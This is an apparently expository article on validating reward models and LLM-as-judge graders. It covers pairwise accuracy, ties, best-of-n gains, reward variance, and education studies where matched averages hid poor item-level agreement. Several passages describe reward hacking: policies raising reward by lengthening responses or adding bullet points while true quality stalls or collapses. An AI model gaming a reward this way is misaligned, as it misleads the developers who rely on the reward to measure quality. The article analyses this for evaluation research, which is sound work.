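| Shifted model | 12, 13, 14 | −7, −6, −5 | 3.5 | 9.5 | −0.45 | The best, both times |
| Reversed model | 4, 3, 2 | 5, 4, 3 | 3.5 | 0.96 | −0.45 | The worst, both times |

The shifted model adds 10 to the labels for prompt A and subtracts 10 from those for prompt B. Its advantages are −1, 0 and 1 for each prompt, the same as if people had supplied the rewards, although the SD of its rewards is ten times too large. The reversed model matches the label distribution both overall and within each prompt, but it would train the policy to write worse responses. Matching the label distribution is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful reward model. The correlation over all six responses also doesn't distinguish the two models.

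Shifts like this arise easily because Bradley-Terry training uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, therefore describe such scores as meaningful only within one prompt. But a developer who wants to discard every response below a fixed cut-off, or to report an average score, needs scores that are comparable across prompts.

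### Pairwise accuracy, rank correlations and ties

Pairwise accuracy is the share of item pairs that the grader puts in the same order as the labels do. Items with the same score complicate the calculation. If we treat the ten essays from the earlier examples as responses to one prompt, they form 45 pairs, and the labels differ in 40 of them.

| Grader | Pairs right, wrong, tied | Ties count as wrong | Ties count as half | Ties left out | Spearman | Kendall |
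|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 34, 2, 4 | 85% | 90% | 94% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Two-mark | 24, 0, 16 | 60% | 80% | 100% | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Grader B | 18, 18, 4 | 45% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Constant | 0, 0, 40 | 0% | 50% | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined |

The two-mark grader's ranking accuracy is either perfect or mediocre, depending on how ties are counted. Counting a tie as half correct suits best-of-n sampling if the software breaks ties at random. Leaving ties out overstates the accuracy of a grader that gives equal marks to answers that are hard to rank. Reward models usually give scores with many decimal places and rarely produce ties, but an auto-rater that marks from 1 to 5 often does, so a comparison between the two can depend on how ties are counted.

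People can also judge two responses to be equal. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) drops the pairs that human voters called a tie. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps ties and counts a tied score as correct only if the true rewards also tie. By that rule, Grader A's accuracy over all 45 pairs would be 78% and the two-mark grader's would be 62%.

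Spearman's coefficient replaces the scores and the labels by their ranks, gives tied items the average of the ranks they share, and takes the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Kendall's coefficient counts pairs. In its simplest form it is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the number of pairs. The table uses the version called tau-b, which allows for ties:

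τ = (C − D)/√(P × Q)

Kendall's τ is (C − D)/√(P × Q), where C and D are the numbers of pairs the grader puts in the right and wrong order, P is the number of pairs whose labels differ, and Q is the number whose grader scores differ. For Grader A, τ is (34 − 2)/√(40 × 40) = 0.80. Without ties, pairwise accuracy is (1 + τ)/2, so either can be calculated from the other.

If scores and labels follow a bivariate normal distribution with correlation r, pairwise accuracy is ½ + arcsin(r)/π. A correlation of 0.3 gives an accuracy of 60%, 0.6 gives 70% and 0.9 gives 86%.

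### How much best-of-n sampling gains

The same assumption gives the expected benefit of choosing the best of 16 responses. Among responses to one prompt, let σ be the standard deviation of the labels and r the correlation between scores and labels.

1. Write z for a response's score, measured in SDs above the average score for that prompt. The response's label is then the average label, plus rσz, plus an error that averages zero and has no relation to z.
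2. The largest of 16 independent draws from a standard bell curve is 1.77 on average. So the chosen response has an average z of 1.77.
3. The choice depends only on z, so the chosen response's error still averages zero.
4. The expected label of the chosen response is therefore 1.77 × r × σ above the average.

The gain is 1.06 label SDs at r = 0.6 and zero at r = 0. At r = −1, the chosen response is 1.77 SDs below average. The reward model's histogram can be identical to the labels' in all three cases.

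| Correlation within the prompt | Best of 2 | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 1.06 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.77 | 2.34 |

A reward model with a correlation of 0.6 needs 16 responses to gain about as much as a perfect one gains from four.

By this formula, more responses always help when r is positive. Real reward models can do worse, because the relation between scores and quality may not hold among the highest scores. Frick and colleagues had four language models answer test questions 32 times each and plotted how often the reward model's top choice was correct as the number of candidates grew. On a set of programming problems, many of the curves eventually fell. A larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong answer that the reward model overrates, and best-of-n sampling selects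 whichever answer scores highest.

Accuracy also varied greatly with the subject. One reward model, InternLM2-7B-Reward, scored the correct answer higher in 73% of mathematics pairs but only 44% of programming pairs, which is worse than the 50% expected from picking at random.

### Pooled and within-prompt ranking

A correlation calculated over responses to many different prompts can come entirely from differences between the prompts. Suppose 25% of the variance in the labels comes from some prompts being easier than others, and the other 75% comes from differences among responses to the same prompt. A grader that ignores the responses but predicts each prompt's average label perfectly will still have a correlation of √0.25 = 0.5 with the labels across all the responses.

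A developer could stretch these scores to match the labels' standard deviation, and if both the scores and the labels are normally distributed, their histograms would match too. The grader would correctly order two-thirds of pairs of responses to different prompts. But it would give tied scores to responses to the same prompt, or order them randomly if its scores contained a little noise, so using it for best-of-16 sampling would be no better than picking one of the 16 responses at random.

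Conversely, suppose a reward model scores each response with its label plus a random offset. The offset is the same for all responses to a prompt, and its SD across prompts is three times that of the labels. The model's pooled correlation is only 0.32, but it gains as much in best-of-16 sampling as any reward model could.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) analyse a similar problem in *V0*. V0 predicts whether a given language model will solve a given question. Its evidence about the language model is a record of 256 earlier questions and results, called the context. A predictor could ignore the question and report the success rate for that context. Zhang and colleagues prove that this shortcut beats constant guessing on the usual training loss whenever success rates differ between contexts. But it gives every question in a context the same score, so its AUC within the context is 0.5. Any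 AUC above that must come from using the question. The same argument applies to reward models, with the prompt in place of the context and the response in place of the question.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that adding a constant to all the scores in a context leaves the gradient of a Bradley-Terry ranking loss unchanged, so training on that loss can't reward the shortcut. In their tests, the ranking loss alone reached a within-context AUC of only .578, which they attribute to overfitting. Combining it with an ordinary prediction loss raised the AUC to .705.

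Their results also show that the better predictor for one kind of ranking can be the worse one for another. They tested several ways of predicting the success of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as its training progressed. A conventional predictor had an AUC of .830 for ordering questions at one stage of training, but it correctly identified which of two stages had the better result on a question only 54.7% of the time. A predictor retrained from scratch at every stage had an AUC of .701 for ordering questions and identified the better stage 85.4% of the time.

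A validation set with one response per prompt can't be used to measure within-prompt ranking, however large it is. A developer who can collect 400 labels could label one response to each of 400 prompts, or four responses to each of 100 prompts. The second design provides 600 pairs of responses that share a prompt. To compute a within-prompt correlation, the developer subtracts each prompt's average score from its responses' scores and its average label from their labels, then correlates the differences.

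### Why the spread within a prompt affects training

A reward model that ranks responses perfectly can still make policy training slow. If it scores eight responses between 0.500 and 0.501, every advantage is close to zero and the policy barely changes.

Razin and colleagues define reward variance as the variance, for a given prompt, of the rewards over the responses the policy is likely to write. It equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two such responses. They prove that the time needed to increase the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum time ten times longer.

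Multiplying all the rewards by a constant greater than 1 would increase their variance, so Razin and colleagues put their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Even on a common scale, the same reward model can have high reward variance for one policy and low variance for another. It may score good responses far above bad ones when the policy rarely writes either, but give nearly equal scores to the responses the policy writes often.

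In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a small language model, Pythia-2.8B, with several reward models. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for human judgment and supplied the "true" reward. Five of the reward models differed in how much of their training data consisted of pairs of responses written by Pythia-2.8B. The researchers made another by moving the true rewards closer together without changing their order.

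| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on responses in the standard dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training with the squeezed reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate ones. In the first couple of passes through the data, one of the imperfect reward models worked better than the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The second correlation is negative partly because it includes the squeezed model, which the researchers had designed to be accurate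 and slow. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. Over longer training, the imperfect reward models lost their lead because the true reward levelled off sooner with them and could fall.

Matching the human spread does not show that a reward model is suited to training. The human SD in a validation report normally covers many prompts, and a grader can match it through differences between prompts, which have no effect on training. A large spread within a prompt doesn't show that the reward model is right either. Shuffling the rewards among the responses to a prompt would leave the reward variance unchanged, and the policy would learn just as readily from the wrong examples.

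Razin and colleagues found something close to this in RM-Gemma-2B, a publicly available reward model. It was inaccurate, scoring 65.4 on RewardBench when two of the other three models scored 88 or more, but it had the highest reward variance for every starting policy they tried. Training with it produced the largest increase in its own reward, but the true reward did not rise correspondingly.

### How well accuracy predicts the trained model

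If a language model can improve slowly even when its reward model is accurate, pairwise accuracy may be a poor predictor of how good the trained model will be. Several groups have tested this by training language models with different reward models and comparing the results.

In 2024, Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to train copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and put the copies on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous responses. After 12,190 votes, four of the nine copies had ratings slightly below the original model's, although the differences were within the margin of error. Of the measures the researchers calculated from human preferences, pairwise accuracy predicted the ratings best. Their best measures had a correlation of about 0.77 with the ratings. Scores on RewardBench, then the standard benchmark, correlated negatively with the ratings.

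Frick and colleagues also checked whether each reward model ranked 20 existing chatbots in the same order as people did. This agreement, measured by Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients, had almost no correlation with the ratings. They suggest that ranking whole chatbots, which averages over many responses, is too coarse to show how a reward model will judge the individual pairs used in training.

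More recent results are less favourable to accuracy. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compared two reward models that write out their reasons before choosing a response:

| Reward model | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference | Right choices with unsound reasons, HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 87.9% | 65.2% | 40.0% |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 88.5% | 65.1% | 59.0% |

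Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B had almost identical accuracy on all three benchmarks. When Lai and colleagues used each to train the same policy, the reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B. They attribute the collapse to correct choices made for the wrong reasons, such as preferring a sympathetic reply because it had bullet points, which a policy can learn to add. This explanation is plausible, but it depends on judgments from another model, Gemini-3-Pro, about which reasons were sound, and two training runs can't rule out other differences between the reward models as the cause.

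*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a similar pattern among reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. RewardBench scores tracked quality overall, but training with a higher-scoring reward model did not always produce a better model. Training with the smallest reward model tended to raise the reward by making responses longer, while response length stayed much more stable with the largest.

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tested whether reward models can pick the response that suits a particular user. Across six reward models, the Spearman correlation between a model's accuracy on the benchmark and the results of using it was 0.26 for best-of-16 sampling and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. With six models, the correlation would have to be about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The least accurate model chose correctly in only 49% to 59% of pairs, depending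 on the topic, but training with it produced the second-best policy. That policy scored 0.329, against 0.333 for the best and 0.077 for the worst.

The same reward model also came second in best-of-16 sampling, which involves no training. Reward variance is a less likely explanation here, because a reward model that ranks the 16 candidates perfectly always picks the best one. More likely, the model's accuracy on the benchmark did not carry over to the candidates. Gemini-3-Flash wrote the benchmark's pairs, in which one response followed the user's wishes and the other deliberately ignored them. A language model with half a billion parameters wrote the 16 candidates, which probably differed from one another in other ways.

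*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical argument that accuracy may mislead even when measured on the right responses, because some mistakes affect training more than others. Overrating a bad response is harmful if the policy can learn to produce it. Misjudging a response that the policy almost never produces makes little difference. Underrating a mediocre response can even help. If the policy often produces mediocre responses and rarely produces excellent ones, training with an accurate reward first shifts it towards the mediocre ones, and progress can then stall for a long time. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre responses as bad, training shifts the policy directly towards the excellent ones.

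They derive a harm-aware version of ranking accuracy from this. Ordinary ranking accuracy counts a mistake whenever a worse response scores at least as high as the preferred one. The harm-aware version does not count the mistake if all the worse responses score below the policy's average reward for that prompt, since training is then unlikely to encourage them. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The harm-aware version usually predicted the gain better, but no version of accuracy reached a Spearman correlation of 0.4 with it, and some correlations were negative.

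These findings are good evidence against choosing a reward model by a small difference in benchmark accuracy, but they do not make the score distribution a better criterion. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on mathematics problems using coin flips as rewards, so the rewards had no connection to the responses. The model's accuracy on a standard test rose by 0.65 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. When the reward was an AI judge's estimate of whether each answer was correct, accuracy rose by 4.65 points. Coin flips would match the label distribution perfectly on any set of problems where half the answers are right.

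### Validation on the policy's own responses

The responses in a fixed validation set may come from other models and be quite different from the policy's. In the experiment by Razin and colleagues, a reward model trained on none of the policy's responses was right on 76.2% of pairs from the standard dataset but only 58.7% of pairs from the policy. A reward model trained entirely on the policy's responses was right on 63.0% and 66.0% respectively. A developer who compared the two on the standard dataset alone would have chosen the one that was less accurate on the policy's responses.

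Training then makes the difference larger. It increases the probability of responses with high rewards, including those that the reward model overrates. These responses may be too rare in the validation set to affect any measure of accuracy and still become common in the policy's output after a few hundred updates. The reward then keeps rising while the quality of the responses stalls or falls, which researchers call reward hacking. The score distribution on the original validation set does not change during training.

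Agnihotri and Kapoor measured a reward's accuracy while the policy was changing. Their judge reads a mathematics answer and estimates the probability that it is correct, without seeing the official solution. They calibrated it once on 1,024 answers from four other language models and then left it alone. Over 100 updates, the policy wrote 25,600 answers in groups of eight, and an answer key showed which were right. They compared the judge with a more ordinary one built on the same underlying language model:

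| Measure on the policy's answers | Their judge | Ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| AUC, all answers pooled | 0.956 | 0.943 |
| Finds the only right answer in a group of eight | 59.3% | 52.3% |
| Average reward minus share of correct answers | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |
| Policy's test accuracy after training | 76.8% | 75.5% |

The pooled AUC was 0.956, close to the maximum of 1, but in groups with only one right answer, the judge failed to pick that answer about 41% of the time. A random choice would miss it 87.5% of the time. These groups are the hardest to rank, and the pooled AUC also reflects the judge's ability to tell easy problems from hard ones.

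The better judge did not clearly train a better policy, since the 1.3-point difference in test accuracy could be chance. Agnihotri and Kapoor point out that in 57% of the groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong. Good ranking can't help in those cases, so the judge's advantage affected fewer than half of the groups used in the updates.

The last measure of reward quality in the table is the gap between the average reward and the share of correct answers. Comparing averages is useful here because a gap that widens during training is a warning of reward hacking. In this run the gap stayed steady for both judges. However, a steady gap does not show that the judge ranks the answers to each problem correctly. Overestimating every answer to a problem by the same amount would do no harm.

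The judge's calibration failed when the researchers switched to 1,758 problems that the policy mostly got wrong. Its average estimate was 0.28, while 17% of the answers were correct. The judge still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.89. The policy reached a test accuracy of 74.1% when trained on the judge's rewards and 75.3% when the answer key supplied them, a difference that could be due to chance.

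Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute this shortfall to overconfidence. But overestimating every answer to a problem by the same amount would not change the advantages, so the narrow margin between right and wrong answers seems a more direct cause. In this run they also gave partial credit for correct steps, and the average reward was 0.73 for right answers and 0.41 for wrong ones. The answer key gives 1 and 0, a margin about three times as wide.

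The answer key provided all 25,600 labels for free. For essays, advice or conversation, a developer would have to pay people to label several new responses from the policy to each prompt, and to repeat this as training changes what the policy writes.

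## Graders whose averages matched and whose item scores did not

In several studies from 2025 and 2026, a grader's average score came close to the human average although many of its individual scores were wrong. Most of these studies concern students' work. The most useful is one in which two language models marked a dental examination, because both passed the same test of averages but only one was a good marker.

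### Two graders of one dental examination

In *Calibration of AI large language models with human subject matter experts*, Hassanein, Hussein and colleagues (2026) collected 2,358 short answers that 262 dental students in Cairo wrote to nine questions. Three experts independently scored each answer out of 12. The label was the average of their scores, unless the scores differed by more than a point, in which case the experts met to agree on one. ChatGPT-4 and DeepSeek-3 then scored the answers using the same marking scheme, without any marked examples.

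| | Experts | ChatGPT-4 | DeepSeek-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 6.8 | About 7.0 | About 7.0 |
| SD | 3.9 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| p-value for the gap from the human mean | | .67 | .37 |
| Correlation with the labels | | .64 | .87 |
| Intraclass correlation (ICC) | | .64 | .87 |
| Exact agreement | | 35.5% | 43.3% |
| Within one point | | 44.1% | 62.4% |
| More than three points out | | 26.9% | 7.5% |

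When ChatGPT-4 was off by more than three points, it was off by six on average, which is half the scale. Based on its means, SDs and correlation, its squared error was only about a fifth lower than if it had given every answer the average label, while DeepSeek-3's was about three-quarters lower. ChatGPT-4's scores also varied far more than their correlation of .64 with the labels justified. A calibrated grader with that correlation would have had scores with an SD of about 2.5.

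The errors mattered most near the boundary between failing and passing. Among answers that the experts had scored from 4 to 7, ChatGPT-4 put 51.5% in a different band from the experts, and DeepSeek-3 put 33.3%. Hassanein and colleagues also ran McNemar's test, which checks whether errors in one direction outnumber errors in the other, and found no significant imbalance for either model.

The tests comparing mean scores cannot have used all 2,358 answers. Given the reported SDs and correlations, the confidence intervals for ChatGPT-4's gap from the human mean (−0.58 to 0.89) and for DeepSeek-3's both fit a sample of about 88 answers. The error percentages also look like fractions of a small sample, since 26.9% is 25 out of 93 and 7.5% is 7 out of 93. But the paper reports these errors as 634 and 177 answers out of 2,358 and mentions no subset, so it is unclear which answers the tests used.

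The difference between the two models is large enough to be convincing even with about 90 answers. The finding of "no significant difference" in the means is weaker evidence, because gaps of the same size across all 2,358 answers would have been significant for both models, and more so for DeepSeek-3, the better grader.

### Fifty essays and eight sets of machine marks

Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant on 50 first-year bioscience essays from a UK university, chosen to cover a wide range of marks. Each model gave marks out of 100 on seven criteria, and the researchers combined these into an overall mark using the course's weights.

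They tried four ways of prompting each model:

- the essay and the marking scheme alone
- the same, but with all the essays one after another in a single chat
- additional context in the form of human marks
- human marks together with the markers' feedback

The human markers' overall marks averaged 66.1. GPT-4o with the plainest prompt, which contained only the essay and the marking scheme, averaged 1.2 marks more, not a significant difference (p = .24). The other seven set-ups' averages all differed significantly from the human one, ranging from 3.6 marks below it to 7.3 above. Someone choosing a set-up by its average would therefore have chosen GPT-4o with the plainest prompt.

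Kay and colleagues analysed the marks with two statistical models. One, the distributional model, estimated the mean and variability of each marker's marks. In this analysis, the machine and human marks looked broadly similar, except that the machines' marks had a narrower range. Shuffling a machine's marks among the essays would not have changed the gaps between the means.

The calibration model predicted an essay's machine mark from its human mark. The predicted mark rose by only 0.038 for each additional human mark, where perfect agreement would give a rise of 1. An essay that a person marked at 50 had a predicted machine mark of about 66, and one marked at 80 had a predicted machine mark of about 67. Differences between the human and machine overall marks for individual essays ranged from −24 to +21, and differences on one criterion, organisation, ranged from −37 to +40.

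Kay and colleagues conclude that the machines tracked essay quality but did not separate weak essays from strong ones clearly enough. That seems generous, since a rise of one machine mark over 30 human marks is close to no tracking. However, the slope and the ranges cover all eight set-ups, so GPT-4o with the plainest prompt may have done somewhat better than the set-ups did overall.

Only one academic marked each essay, so some of the disagreement is probably human error, but that can't explain much of the flat slope. Random error in the human marks multiplies the slope by their reliability, so even if half the variance in those marks were error, the slope against true quality would be only about 0.08.

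GPT-4o's marks differed from the human ones, but they were not random. When it marked 15 of the essays five times, its overall marks were very consistent, with an ICC of .97 between runs.

### A clinical examination and a life-support test

In *The Validity of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Evaluating Medical Students* (2025), Yokose, Hirosawa and colleagues had 11 medical students in Japan interview a mock patient with abdominal pain and write notes. Pairs of physicians watched the videos, read the notes and agreed on scores from 1 to 6 in six areas. ChatGPT-4 scored the same areas from transcripts and the notes.

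For history taking, ChatGPT-4 and the physicians had the same median score, 5, and the same interquartile range, 4 to 5 (p > .99), but the ICC was only .36. For patient care and communication, both medians were again 5 and the difference was not significant (p = .06), but the ICC was zero. ChatGPT-4 gave significantly higher scores in the other four areas. For example, its median score for patient notes was 6, while the physicians' was 4.

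With only 11 students, these results are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the ICC in history taking runs from −.32 to .78, so agreement could have been anything from nonexistent to good. The physicians could also see gestures and examination technique that a transcript leaves out. The study illustrates how identical summary statistics can occur alongside weak agreement, but it is poor evidence of how well ChatGPT-4 marks.

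Matching averages can also accompany good agreement. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of basic life support practice skills based on artificial intelligence technology*, built a system that uses video, sound and a sensor inside a mannequin to check 50 steps of a resuscitation test, each worth two points. An examiner scored the same nurses through one-way glass. For 85 nurses, the system's mean was 81.95 and the examiners' mean was 82.35, with standard deviations of 9.13 and 8.65. The intraclass correlation was .868. A camera or sensor can detect many of the steps directly, which probably makes them easier to score than essay quality.

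Two of the paper's figures are inconsistent, though. The reported SD of the differences between the two scores, 9.89, would imply a correlation of only about .38, whereas the ICC of .868 implies an SD of about 4.6. The ICC is more likely to be right because it is consistent with the other statistics in the same table.

Sorting these results by the p-value for the difference in averages does not put the graders in order of agreement:

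| Grader and task | Human and machine averages | p-value | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4, history taking | Medians 5 and 5 | Above .99 | .36 |
| Life-support system | Means 82.35 and 81.95 | .77 | .87 |
| ChatGPT-4, dental answers | Means 6.8 and about 7.0 | .67 | .64 |
| DeepSeek-3, dental answers | Means 6.8 and about 7.0 | .37 | .87 |
| ChatGPT-4, patient communication | Medians 5 and 5 | .06 | 0 |

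All five would pass a test that asks only whether the averages differ significantly.

### Auto-raters that score AI outputs

The evidence on auto-raters that score AI outputs is weaker than the evidence from education, because the studies are small or the averages match only loosely. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) comes closest to the dental study. Four language models judged whether medical AI systems had responded appropriately when a question left out important information. The study compared their verdicts on 50 responses with a consensus of clinicians, which the study's author had influenced. The consensus approved 54% of the responses.

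| Judge | Wrongly approved | Wrongly rejected | Total errors | Gap in approval rate | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 10 | 4 | 14 | +12 points | No |
| Gemini | 12 | 3 | 15 | +18 points | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 1 | 17 | +30 points | Yes |
| Opus | 16 | 3 | 19 | +26 points | Yes |

Grok passed the comparison of approval rates and Gemini failed it, but Grok made only one fewer error. GPT-5.5 had the largest gap in approval rate and still made fewer errors than Opus. However, a gap of 12 points is not a close match. Its confidence interval runs from −2 to +27 points, so the sample was too small to rule out a gap of zero.

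Prometheus 2, the fine-tuned grader, is another partial case. The distribution of its scores for AI-written code looked fairly human, but only in general shape. According to *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, its scores correlated with human scores at .39 for translating code between programming languages and .40 for writing new code. The two human evaluators' scores correlated with each other at .86 and .80 on the same tasks, and the best auto-rater reached .81 on translation. For summaries of code, Prometheus 2's correlation was −.17, though the other automatic methods also had trouble with summaries.

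A search-engine study, *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025), found a similar pattern when it compared a language model's relevance scores for passages of text with human scores. The model scored passages about 0.28 points higher than humans did on average, but the gap on individual passages was often larger. The Bland-Altman limits, the range expected to contain about 95% of the differences (human score minus model score), ran from roughly −2.1 to 1.62.

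All of these graders are auto-raters. Reward models' raw scores are usually not on the human scale, so their averages can rarely be compared with human averages.

Other auto-raters don't match the human average but are still useful. *A condition-aware retrieval-augmented decision support framework for tomato cultivation management* compared five AI systems that answer growers' questions. On 40 samples, its auto-rater's scores averaged 0.42 points higher than the human experts' on a 10-point scale. But its average quadratic weighted kappa with the experts was .72, close to the .75 between the experts themselves, and it ranked the five systems in the same order as they did.

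### Errors that cancel

A grader's average is right whenever the points it wrongly adds equal the points it wrongly takes away. The gap between its mean and the correct mean can therefore be tiny even if its average absolute error is large. Dividing that gap by the average absolute error and subtracting the result from 1 gives the share of the error that cancelled.

| Grader | Average absolute error | Gap between means | Share of error that cancels |
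|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4, dental answers | 2.4 | +0.16 | 94% |
| DeepSeek-3, dental answers | 1.3 | +0.18 | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.6 | +9.5 | 49% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 27.7 | +23.0 | 17% |

On average, ChatGPT-4 added about 1.3 points too many and deducted about 1.1 too many per dental answer. DeepSeek-3's error was just over half as large, but its mean score was slightly further from the human mean because less of its error cancelled out.

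The last two rows come from *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), which tested small language models as judges. Qwen's scores correlated with human ratings at only .34 and LLaMA's at only .28, and a comparison of means would have shown that both were weak. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), hardly any error cancelled on a set of 258 essays because, for most of the judges, between 97% and 99.5% of the wrong scores were too low. Comparing averages works well for detecting graders like these, which are consistently harsh or generous.

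Whether a grader's errors cancel out can depend on which items are in the sample. In *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) ran six GPT and Llama models on more than 5,000 student essays. The models tended to score short or underdeveloped essays higher than people did, and longer essays with minor spelling or grammar mistakes lower. Suppose a grader scores every short essay one point too high and every long essay one point too low. In a sample with equal numbers of each, its mean will be right. In a class where 80% of the essays are short, the same grader's mean will be 0.6 points too high.

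A smaller gap between the means can come with a larger typical error. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and expert evaluation in endodontic education* had ChatGPT-4o and an expert score students' root-canal work on several criteria. On the evenness of the filling, the average gap was 0.21 points, with Bland-Altman limits from −1.99 to 2.4. On the taper of the canal, the average gap was larger, at 0.63, but the limits were narrower, from −0.87 to 2.13. These figures imply a root mean squared error of about 1.1 points for evenness and 1.0 for taper. Subtracting the average gap from every score would reduce the taper error to about 0.8 but would barely change the evenness error.

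Averaging a grader's scores over many items relies on the same cancellation of errors. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared human ratings of 300 AI responses with the average ratings of several LLM judges. For single responses, the correlations ranged from .14 for deference to .60 for guardedness. Agreement was substantially better when the scores were averaged for each of the 25 AI models that had written the responses.

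### Compression towards the middle

A grader that gives nearly every essay a middling mark will match the human average if that average is middling too. Kay and colleagues found that machine marks varied less than human marks in every set-up and on every criterion. On individual criteria, the machine marks were 28% to 76% as variable as the human marks.

The predicted machine mark was about 66 or 67 whatever the human mark, so the averages matched because the human average in this class happened to be 66.1. If the same relationship held in a class with a human average of 55, the machine average would be about 11 marks too high.

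The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* describes a larger study from May 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each marked 761 psychology essays from three UK universities. On average, every model gave several marks fewer than people did to essays that people had marked at 75, and several marks more to essays they had marked at 50. The models agreed most closely with people on essays marked from the upper 50s to the low 60s.

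The graders gave the same degree class as the human markers to 63% of the essays from Cambridge, 53% from Nottingham and 35% from Manchester Metropolitan. The researchers suspect that the range of marks explains the difference, since it was narrowest at Cambridge and widest at Manchester Metropolitan.

Even a calibrated grader scores weak essays too high and strong ones too low when researchers group the items by human score, so this pattern is not always a sign of compression. ChatGPT-4's dental scores varied more than the experts' did, yet its mean, SD and correlation with the experts imply that it would give an average of about 3.6 to answers they scored at 2 and about 10.6 to answers they scored at 12. Hassanein and colleagues call the over-scoring of wrong answers an "optimistic bias", but weak correlation may explain much of it in ChatGPT-4's case.

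A grader can also agree well with people even when it squeezes some of its scores into a narrow range. In *MAGIC* (Jordan, Yin and colleagues, 2025), several copies of a language model each scored one aspect of an essay, and another copy combined their assessments. On 48 practice essays for a graduate admissions test, the scores for single aspects clustered near the middle, while people used the whole range. The best version's overall scores still reached a quadratic weighted kappa of .81.

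Comparing means will reveal when a grader's scores center on a different value from human scores. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) includes the scores that people and several language models gave to AI-written summaries. For coherence, people gave a quarter of the summaries the top score of 5. Gemini-Flash gave almost none a 5 and scored 91% at 2 or 3, so its mean was about 2.6, compared with a human mean of 3.5. Showing it four graded examples raised its mean to about 3.1.

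### Totals that hide errors on single criteria

Many graders score several criteria and add up the scores. The error in the average total is the weighted sum of the average errors on the criteria, so errors in opposite directions can cancel in the total. With seven equally weighted criteria, a grader can score one criterion 8 points too low and still get the average total right if it scores each of the other six about 1.3 points too high.

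In Kay and colleagues' study, GPT-4o with the plainest prompt was the only set-up whose overall average matched, but it marked presentation 8 marks too low on average. This was the largest under-marking of any criterion by any of the eight set-ups. The presentation mark would have misled a student who used the criterion marks to decide what to improve, even if the overall mark had been right.

*Using Generative AI to Appraise the Quality of Medical Education Research Studies* found opposite errors of this kind in a much larger sample. Three language models scored 1,423 research articles on a standard quality checklist. They gave lower scores than people did for sampling and higher scores for evidence that the measurements were valid, and both differences were large. These errors would partly cancel in a total score. The ICCs for the separate parts of the checklist ranged from .24 to .81.

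A grader can be useless on one criterion even when its total scores correlate highly with human totals. In *TogoMCP*, people and an LLM judge scored answers to 20 biology questions, with and without a tool for searching databases. The judge's total scores had a correlation of .91 with the human totals. For the improvement that the tool made on each question, the correlation was .77 for the total, .75 for recall (how much of the relevant information an answer included), and .04 for readability. The tool raised people's readability scores by 0.57 points on a five-point scale, but raised the judge's by only 0.02.

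## Validating a grader on few human labels

With 50 labels, a developer can estimate the average human score fairly well but can only roughly measure how well a grader agrees with humans on individual items. Comparing score distributions is then tempting because they usually appear to match. A grader fitted to the labels tends to have about the right average and range even if it ranks the items incorrectly, and a small sample is unlikely to reveal a moderate gap between the human and grader averages.

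### What a grader learns first

The average and standard deviation (SD) are only two numbers, and fifty randomly chosen labels are enough to estimate the average to within about 0.28 SDs and the SD to within about 20%, at 95% confidence. To tell good essays from bad ones, a grader must learn how an essay's many features relate to its label, which takes much more data.

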